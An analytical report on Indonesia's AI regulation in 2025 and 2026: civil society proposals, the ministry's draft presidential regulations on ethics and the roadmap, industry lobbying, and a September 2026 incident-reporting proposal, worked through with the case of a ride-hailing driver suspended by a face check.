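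The number of submissions is uncertain too. Werner (2025), in *Indonesia Launches Public Consultation on National AI Roadmap and Ethics Guidelines*, wrote that the ministry reported in September that it had received more than 400, with requests for clearer governance, closer alignment with data protection law and more guidance for particular sectors. Werner does not identify the ministry's statement and gives 22 August as the closing date, although the deadline was extended. The figure is also close to the task force's 443 members, so someone may have confused the two.

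The ministry does not appear to have published the submissions or a response to them. In May 2026, Digital Policy Alert's database entry *Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs National Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* (2025) still listed the consultation as being processed. Without the submissions or a revised text to compare with the August draft, outsiders cannot tell whether any of the comments led to changes in the roadmap.

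The ministry answered doubts about consultation by describing how many people had taken part and how varied they were. Nezar said he expected the result to represent stakeholders' interests sufficiently. The attendance figures show that the ministry included critics, which is more than it had done with the 2020 blocking rules, but not that it accepted their proposals.

### The joint position paper

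ICT Watch led the work on the civil society paper, which began with two online meetings in June 2025 and ended with an in-person meeting on 28 June. Seventeen organisations contributed, including ELSAM, SAFEnet, the Alliance of Independent Journalists and the Center for Digital Society at Universitas Gadjah Mada. EngageMedia and ICT Watch handed the paper to the ministry on 6 August and, according to Rochmah, got a positive response. The white paper came out two days later, so the handover can hardly have changed it, but earlier comments in the working groups could have. The groups had evidently seen some version of the white paper, because they mention its definition of AI.

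They wanted a "smart mix" of binding rules and voluntary measures, an idea taken from the UN's principles on business and human rights. The state would set minimum requirements in law, and companies would add industry standards and their own commitments.

The main duty on companies would be human rights due diligence. A company that sells recruitment software, for example, would have to find out whether the software screens out disabled applicants, fix any problem, keep checking and report the results. Pamungkas and colleagues would take into account the size and revenue of developers and users, and allow a preparation period before the duty applied in full, but they suggest no thresholds. Revenue is also a poor guide to danger, since a small company can sell face recognition to the police.

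Until due diligence became compulsory, companies would assess themselves with a standard toolkit. Self-assessment would also cover systems that are not high-risk and would otherwise face little scrutiny. The paper argues that self-regulation costs the state little and that companies mostly comply because it usually rests on contracts. This argument is the paper's least convincing. It cites the customer ratings that online platforms use to make sellers improve, yet elsewhere the paper criticises opaque ratings for cutting gig workers' incomes. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the critics' own objection to the 2023 circular, that careless companies ignore guidance nobody enforces.

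A regulatory sandbox, which ELSAM had already suggested in 2024, would also help officials learn which rules were workable. According to the position paper, the best time for a sandbox is before a country settles its AI rules, but this timing did not fit the ministry's schedule. VOI reported in *Komdigi Calls To Conduct Public Test Roadmap AI In August* that Nezar hoped in July to get the presidential regulation through legal checks by September.

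The groups also asked for a standing forum of government, companies, academics, civil society and the people AI affects. It would refer victims to legal, psychological or financial help, record incidents and risks, and let its members discuss policy. Someone whose face was used in a sexual deepfake could go to the forum instead of working out alone whether to approach the police, the platform or the ministry. The paper calls for the forum to have "adequate authority" but does not specify who would pay for it or whether agencies would have to follow its advice.

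The groups' sharpest objection was that the roadmap gave people no effective way to seek a remedy. They took this as a sign that states and companies still paid too little attention to people harmed by technology. They wanted the white paper to explain how complaints to companies, claims in court and state remedies would work together. Companies would have to run their own complaint channels, and the state would remain responsible for a prompt and adequate legal remedy.

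The last major proposal is a presumption of liability. If a faulty AI system caused a loss, the business would have to pay unless it could prove that it was not at fault. A customer locked out of a payment app by a failed face check would not need to obtain the software and find the error. Pamungkas and colleagues would build this on the Consumer Protection Law of 1999, which already makes businesses disprove fault in some compensation claims. The change for an ordinary customer would therefore be smaller than it sounds. It would be harder to extend the rule to a chain of data suppliers, developers and operators, and to people who never bought anything, such as a job applicant rejected by recruitment software.

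The paper also called for data protection impact assessments when public bodies process personal data with AI, for data centres to avoid coal power, and for AI policy to stay independent of the state's security agenda.

### What the white paper took up

The white paper is mainly a development plan. Besides the sovereign fund, it covers computing infrastructure, research, training and priority uses up to 2045. It overlaps with the civil society proposals mostly in its governance provisions and in the ethics guidelines published with it.

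| Civil society proposal | Closest match in the ministry's 2025 drafts |
|---|---|
| Binding rules with voluntary measures | Planned presidential regulation; ethics guidelines of unclear legal status |
| Human rights due diligence | None reported |
| Self-assessment | Included in the ethics guidelines |
| Regulatory sandbox | Open sandbox platform across sectors |
| Standing forum | National task force to coordinate and monitor the roadmap |
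| Redress | Incident reporting, with no reported route to compensation |
| Presumption of liability | None reported |

Several of these matches are loose. Azhar describes the sandbox as part of the plan for research and industrial innovation, where it would support experiments and collaboration. The civil society groups wanted one that would also help regulators learn what to require. The coordinating task force would track the roadmap with indicators and regular reviews, according to *White paper on the National Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* (2026), a summary that Indonesia supplied to the OECD. The summary includes a promise to involve civil society in carrying out the roadmap but does not mention help for victims.

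On security, the ministry seems to have done the opposite of what the position paper suggested. The paper labelled the military and law enforcement high-risk, which implied extra safeguards, but BSA noted that the draft ethics guidelines exempted national defence and national security. If police face recognition counted as national security, the guidelines would not have applied to it.

Similarities between the roadmap and the civil society position paper do not prove that the paper influenced it. The ministry had announced its plan for a more binding presidential regulation in July, according to VOI's *Komdigi Prepares Presidential Decree For More Binding AI Regulations*, before it received the paper. Sandboxes and self-assessment are common in other countries' AI policies, and almost anyone on the task force could have suggested them. They are also among the easier civil society proposals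 to adopt. The proposals with no reported counterpart in the roadmap are those that would have given an injured person a claim against a company.

The civil society groups kept asking for redress after the white paper came out, including later in August at a meeting in Kuala Lumpur attended by Henke Yunkins of the Indonesian task force. Groups from the region also recommended an independent oversight body and a working group that included different ethnic communities, according to Rochmah (2025) in *DRAPAC25*. In September 2026, SAFEnet's Ramzy M. was still asking for a way to assign responsibility for redress (*Usulan Perubahan dan atau Penambahan Kelompok Masyarakat Sipil untuk Pelaporan Insiden KA*, 2026).

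Iradat Wirid, a researcher at Gadjah Mada's Center for Digital Society, had different priorities from the position paper, although the centre had contributed to it. In remarks on 25 August, reported by Universitas Gadjah Mada, he welcomed the white paper's attention to AI's social and cultural sides but thought Indonesia was not fully ready to adopt it. He wanted the government to put education first. People who do not understand AI are easier to deceive with deepfakes, and in his view blocking and content moderation alone will not give them "natural immunity". He also warned that concentrating digital infrastructure in Java would widen social inequality.

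The white paper's priorities partly overlap with Wirid's. Its targets are to train 100,000 people in AI a year, about 70,000 as users and only about 9,000 as specialist developers, and to make 20 million citizens AI-literate by 2029. Better education would help voters recognise a fabricated video, but someone rejected for a job by an algorithm would still need an explanation and somewhere to appeal.

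BSA, a software industry group, wanted the guidelines to concentrate on high-risk uses and to drop incident reporting, which it thought would duplicate existing duties. If the ministry kept incident reporting, BSA wanted it limited to cases where a high-risk system caused serious physical damage, a safety risk or bodily injury. Under that limit, a sexual deepfake or the wrongful suspension of a driver's account would not normally have to be reported.

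## The draft presidential regulations of 2026

The ministry turned its 2025 white paper and ethics guidelines into two draft presidential regulations, one on AI ethics and one on a national AI roadmap for 2026 to 2029. The president can issue such regulations without a vote in parliament, and they are binding, unlike the 2023 circular. By early December 2026 there was no report that President Prabowo had signed either.

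### The ethics draft

The best-documented version of the ethics draft is dated 27 January 2026. It keeps the circular's nine values but covers more people and organisations. According to *Limiting the Unlimited* (2026), a guide by the law firm Makarim & Taira S., the draft applies to end users, to government bodies including courts and legislatures, and to "sectoral actors", which supply data for AI or develop, provide or operate it. A bank that buys a finished system and uses it is an operator, so the draft clearly covers it, whereas the circular left this in doubt.

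The draft also sorts uses of AI into three tiers, as many critics of the circular had wanted:

| Tier | Test | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Threatens users' safety and human rights | Real-time face recognition in public spaces without a legal basis; social scoring |
| High | Uses sensitive personal data, or may significantly affect rights, safety, work, health, law enforcement or essential services | Support for medical diagnosis; credit scoring |
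| Low | Poses little or no threat to rights or safety | Chatbots that give office hours; shopping recommendations |

These tiers depend mainly on what a system does rather than who uses it, so a police chatbot that gives opening hours would probably be low-risk. The ban on live face recognition applies only where there is no legal basis for using it, so police could keep using it if their general policing powers count as a legal basis.

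Sectoral actors would need safeguards at every stage, including human control and protection against misuse. High-risk systems would also need the impact assessment that the PDP Law requires. *Indonesian Ethics On Artificial Intelligence* (Putri, 2026) lists four ways to monitor compliance: self-assessment, incident reports, regular reports by ministries on their sectors, and a shared monitoring system that the draft barely describes. Monitoring would not cover sensitive defence and security matters or non-commercial research. Organisations would have two years to prepare.

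No single body would supervise all this. According to Juwita (2025), in *AI rules pushed to 2026 as Indonesian government charts next move*, ministries would write their own AI guidelines once the roadmap was out, and the rules for each sector would provide for detailed enforcement. The communications ministry could set up a national AI ethics forum to coordinate them but, according to Putri, would not have to.

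The draft does not expressly provide for sanctions, so a company that skipped its self-assessment would break a binding rule that sets no penalty. Makarim & Taira S. warn businesses that they could still face action under the ITE Law, the PDP Law or copyright law. The draft improves on the circular, though only slightly for anyone worried about careless companies.

### The roadmap draft

The roadmap draft is mostly about building an AI industry. Fitrianggraeni and Putri, of the law firm Anggraeni and Partners, describe financing through public-private partnerships and the sovereign AI fund from the white paper. Investors would have to include plans to train local talent. Fast-track projects would use AI to predict food prices, screen for tuberculosis and detect hoaxes.

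Under Article 9, the communications minister would lead the coordinating task force planned in the white paper. The task force would also keep ministries from issuing overlapping rules. Academics, industry associations and civil society would take part, so critics would be represented, but the minister would lead the evaluation of a programme that the minister's own staff had designed. This is awkward for hoax detection, because the ministry already decides which content platforms must remove, and civil society has long disputed the ministry's definitions.

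According to Noer and Putra's *Consolidation Without Completion* (2026), the government also wants AI to help decide who receives cash transfers. Under the ethics draft, this use would presumably count as high-risk, because an error could leave a poor household without money. The roadmap and the ethics rules therefore need to take effect together, or officials could start using such systems before they are required to assess them.

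### Submission and delay

In September 2025, deputy minister Nezar Patria hoped to complete the legal process for the regulations by the end of that year, The Jakarta Post reported in *AI regulations slated for this year amid talent, investment shortage*. In October, the government postponed the launch to early 2026. By late February, the ethics regulation was 90% complete and awaiting the president's signature, according to Kuniawan (2026).

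In June, Juwita (2026) reported in *Govt under pressure from US Big Tech as AI rules near launch* that the ministry had submitted both drafts to the State Secretariat, which handles regulations before they reach the president. This is hard to reconcile with the minister's statement in October 2025 that the roadmap was already at the State Secretariat. Either the State Secretariat had sent the roadmap back for changes, or the first submission was less final than the minister's statement suggested.

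On 27 July the ministry announced that drafting was complete, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs announced completion of drafting* (2026). MLex's *Indonesia to pursue AI law after presidential regulation lays groundwork* (2026) summarises a statement by Nezar that other ministries had finished their review and only the president's approval was missing. Both accounts refer to one regulation covering the roadmap and ethics, while the June report described two. The government may have merged them, or the singular may be shorthand.

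Little seems to have changed since then. At the start of October, Erik and Sabini's *AS Sudah Buat Regulasi AI, RI Jangan Sampai Tertinggal!* (2026) still reported complaints that Indonesians used AI too freely because no regulation governed it. In November the ministry was preparing rules against attacks by AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little human help), according to CNN Indonesia's *Antisipasi Serangan Agen AI, Komdigi Siapkan Regulasi* (2026).

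### Pressure from US companies

The government was under pressure from "US Big Tech", according to the headline of Juwita's June report. American business groups had been arguing their case openly for months. In February, BSA (2026) objected to the ethics draft's definition of AI, its risk categories, and its rules on monitoring and incident reporting. In March, it asked for a public consultation before the president issued the regulation, and for rules focused on high-risk uses.

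The US Chamber of Commerce tied its requests to Indonesia's bid to join the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy economies. Torres and Llewellyn (2026), two of its staff, called AI rules one of the most visible tests of that bid. They wanted proportionate duties, few prescriptive mandates and continuing talks with industry instead of one-off consultations. Indonesia also made commitments on data transfers in a February trade agreement with the United States, as Rajah & Tann Asia notes, so the US government has its own interest in Indonesian digital rules.

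It is unclear whether the lobbying changed either text. BSA's lobbying in 2026 cannot have removed the sanctions, because its first submission that year came on 13 February and the version dated 27 January already lacked a full sanctions regime. Earlier advice may have had more influence. BSA had asked for non-binding guidelines in 2025. VOI's *Komdigi Boosts Two AI Presidential Regulations* reports that in September that year the head of KORIKA, an Indonesian AI body that helped draft the rules, urged care over sanctions.

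Industry and civil society agreed that the ministry should consult more, but they wanted nearly opposite results from the consultation, particularly on incident reporting.

### Is a presidential regulation enough?

Two prominent objections came from outside civil society. In May Dave Laksono, a Golkar politician and deputy chair of the parliamentary commission on communications and defence, criticised the roadmap as merely normative, meaning that it set out principles with little to enforce them. In September The Jakarta Post's editorial *Safeguarding Indonesia's AI future* (2026) argued that executive orders and administrative decrees alone could not govern such a consequential technology.

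The legal case for a statute is strong. A presidential regulation ranks below a law, so it cannot override the PDP Law's exemption for law enforcement. It also cannot create criminal offences, and a later president could replace it without parliament's approval. But a statute would not necessarily be stricter, because parliament could pass an AI law with the same vague duties and lack of penalties.

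Nezar answers that the presidential regulation is an initial framework, and that the government will later draft a comprehensive AI law that fits with existing rules on data and online content. The ministry said much the same in 2023, when it presented the circular as a bridge to legislation. Nezar's answer is less convincing because it gives no date for the law.

In November, parliament's Commission I, of which Laksono is deputy chair, proposed an AI bill for the 2027 legislative programme, the list of bills that parliament plans to work on. Putra (2026), in *Komisi I DPR Usulkan RUU Kecerdasan Artifisial Masuk Prolegnas 2027*, reported that the commission wanted to catch up with neighbouring countries. CNN Indonesia's *Komisi I Usul RUU AI Masuk Prolegnas di DPR* (2026) also reported the proposal. Listing the bill would not guarantee that parliament debates or passes it.

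The ministry has moved towards its critics on substance. In August Nezar said that uniform rules crush innovation in low-risk AI while providing too few safeguards for high-risk systems, which is close to what critics had said about the circular. He promised human oversight, algorithms that people can explain and audit, and risk assessments from the design stage, according to *Indonesia's AI rules to target risks from autonomous systems* (Kurniawan, 2026). These promises mostly concern what developers do before something goes wrong, and do not explain how an injured person gets a decision reversed.

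Academic opinion is less hostile to the drafts than the editorial. Noer and Putra, fellows at Gadjah Mada's Center for Digital Society, defend the reliance on self-assessment. They argue that a strict regime might be unenforceable, because Indonesian regulators are still learning to oversee AI and much of the technology comes from foreign companies that are hard to reach. They also warn that rules drafted in 2025 are already behind the technology, and recommend a review every two or three years.

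Their main warning about people's rights is drawn from Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, which averaged people's incomes to find welfare overpayments and, without human oversight, sent false debt notices to people whose working hours varied. Indonesia could repeat this with cash transfers. The example also shows a limit of self-assessment, since an agency that believes in its formula may well rate itself favorably. Weak regulators are a good reason to start with a few dangerous uses, but not to leave out appeals, which the agency or company running the system could handle with its own staff.

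### The September proposal on incident reporting

Civil society's most detailed response in 2026 dealt with such complaints. Ramzy M. of SAFEnet wrote it with an independent contributor and others from EngageMedia, the feminist digital rights group PurpleCode Collective, the press legal aid organisation LBH Pers and a German development programme. They responded to the implementing rules that the ministry was preparing under the ethics regulation, and set their own clauses beside the ministry's.

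The ministry's short draft article lets users report a complaint or an ethics violation to the responsible director general, the operator, or both. Users must identify themselves and the operator, describe what happened and attach evidence. The groups found no deadlines in the draft article, so they wrote new articles. They also marked several of the draft's definitions as "unknown", including that of an AI incident, which suggests that their copy was incomplete or that the ministry had not yet written those definitions.

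The proposal's biggest change is to who may complain. The ministry's draft defines a user as someone who uses an AI system directly. The two people whom police wrongly identified by face recognition after the 2022 attack on Ade Armando would not qualify as users, because police used the system on them. The proposal would let anyone affected file a report, directly or through an organisation, and would protect them from losing service for doing so.

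The proposed definition of an AI incident is very broad. It covers any event in the life cycle of AI that causes loss or violates human rights, including environmental damage from supporting infrastructure. Ramzy cites residents of Batam who had water for only a few hours a day in 2024, while 18 data centres were being built and water flowed constantly in the industrial area. Under the proposal, they could report this as an AI incident. The director general would then have seven working days to pass the report to the responsible agency, which may delay action on the water shortage.

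To show the need for a reporting system, the proposal cites at least 123 incidents affecting 162 people since 2022, based on EngageMedia's media monitoring. The count includes publicly reported events that a researcher finds and in which they see signs that AI played a part, even if nobody has established that AI caused the harm.

This method can show that certain kinds of harm occur, but not how often, because nobody knows how many incidents went unreported. It is also more likely to pick up celebrity deepfakes than a driver's locked account. The count of 162 people cannot be complete either. The proposal also mentions a claimed leak of data on 58 million students in February 2026. If that was an AI incident, the count is far too low, and if it was an ordinary security failure, it is a weak argument for AI rules.

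If the project counted the same way throughout, a total of 123 by September would mean only 19 new incidents in 2026, against 74 in 2025. The researchers may not have caught up with the news, so the drop is not good evidence that AI had become safer.

### A suspended driver under three texts

Suppose a ride-hailing driver has to take a selfie before starting work. The app fails to match it with the photograph on file, although both show the driver, and suspends the account. The table compares what the driver could do under the circular, the ministry's draft article and the proposed articles.

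| | 2023 circular | Ministry's draft | September proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where to complain | No route | Operator or director general | Operator or director general |
| Operator's receipt | None | No deadline | 24 hours |
| Operator's substantive reply | None | No deadline | 10 working days |
| Operator's resolution | None | No deadline | 30 days, extendable once by 30 |
| Human review | No right to one | Not in the complaint article | Written result with reasons in 14 days |
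| System logs | No duty to keep them | Not in the complaint article | At least five years |

The driver counts as a user under the ministry's draft because they use the face check directly. The check is high-risk because it processes biometric data, so the company should have assessed it in advance. But if the driver complained and sent a screenshot of the failed match, the company could leave the complaint unanswered for months without missing a deadline.

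The proposal would also help workers before they file a complaint. AI output could not be the sole ground for a decision with legal or other significant effects, and the article expressly covers suspensions and penalties for people who earn their living through an app. A company could therefore not suspend or penalise them over a failed selfie alone. In the executive summary, this rule is worded as if operators could use AI only for such decisions, which reverses its meaning. The company would also have to explain, free of charge, that AI was involved, what kinds of data it used and which factors mattered most.

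If the driver asked for a review on 1 March, the company would have to send a written result by 15 March. The reviewer would need the competence and authority to overturn the suspension. The logs would record the time, input, output and model version, and who was supervising the model. A separate incident report could take until 31 March, or 30 April with an extension. If the company then found the report justified, it would have up to 90 days to correct the decision, possibly until late July.

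Nothing in the proposed articles restores a driver's account while the case is open, which leaves the driver without income for a long time. This may matter more to drivers than any of the deadlines. But face checks help to stop strangers from driving on borrowed accounts, and if a failed check could never suspend an account by itself, an impostor could keep collecting passengers until an employee looked at the case. A short automatic lock followed by a review within a day or two would serve both drivers and passengers better.

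The clause on complainants' identities needs redrafting. It requires the company and the director general to hide the complainant's identity from the party complained about, unless the complainant agrees in writing. This makes sense for a whistleblower, but if the complaint is about a closed account, the company cannot reopen it without knowing whose it is.

If the company handled the report badly or ignored its duties, the driver could sue under the ITE Law, and would not have to use the reporting system first. The articles do not include the presumption of liability that civil society groups sought in 2025. The driver might still have to show what went wrong, although the logs would make that easier.

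### Could companies and the ministry keep up?

A large ride-hailing company could meet most of these deadlines. Software can send a receipt within 24 hours, and such companies already have support staff. The human reviews would cost more, because the reviewers need real authority and a bad software update could produce thousands of requests at once.

Small firms would find compliance harder, and the proposal makes no allowance for size. A shop with a chatbot would need a public reporting system that works with screen readers, a channel for people without internet access, a named person in charge and five years of logs. The EU provision that the groups cite requires companies to keep logs for only six months. Keeping logs for five years could also mean storing selfies for that long, which conflicts with the groups' aim of having companies hold less biometric data. The 2025 position paper proposed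 taking size and revenue into account for human rights due diligence. The same approach would work here, with the full duties applying only to high-risk systems and large operators.

Serious incidents have a tighter deadline. Operators would have to notify the director general within 72 hours of learning of the incident, then complete an early report within a further 14 days. The 72-hour limit looks feasible, since the PDP Law already sets the same limit for notifying people of data breaches. One driver's suspension would probably not count as serious, but a fault that locked out a large number of drivers probably would. The groups are therefore closer to BSA than they first appear, as both would limit compulsory reporting to severe cases. They disagree about what is severe, because BSA's definition is based on physical damage, safety and injury.

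The ministry may struggle to handle the reports it receives. The director general would have ten working days to reply to a report and 60 days to resolve it, and would have to publish statistics every year. A small team could handle the rate in EngageMedia's records, about two incidents a month, but a free official channel open to everyone affected would attract far more, especially as drivers could go to the ministry without first complaining to the company. Requiring most people to complain to the operator first would reduce the ministry's workload, with exceptions for urgent cases and sexual abuse.

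The proposal also has no fines for late replies by companies or the ministry. If the director general rejects a report, the complainant could object to the minister within 14 days, but this keeps the appeal inside the same ministry. The independent data protection authority might have been a better place for cases like the driver's, but it did not exist.
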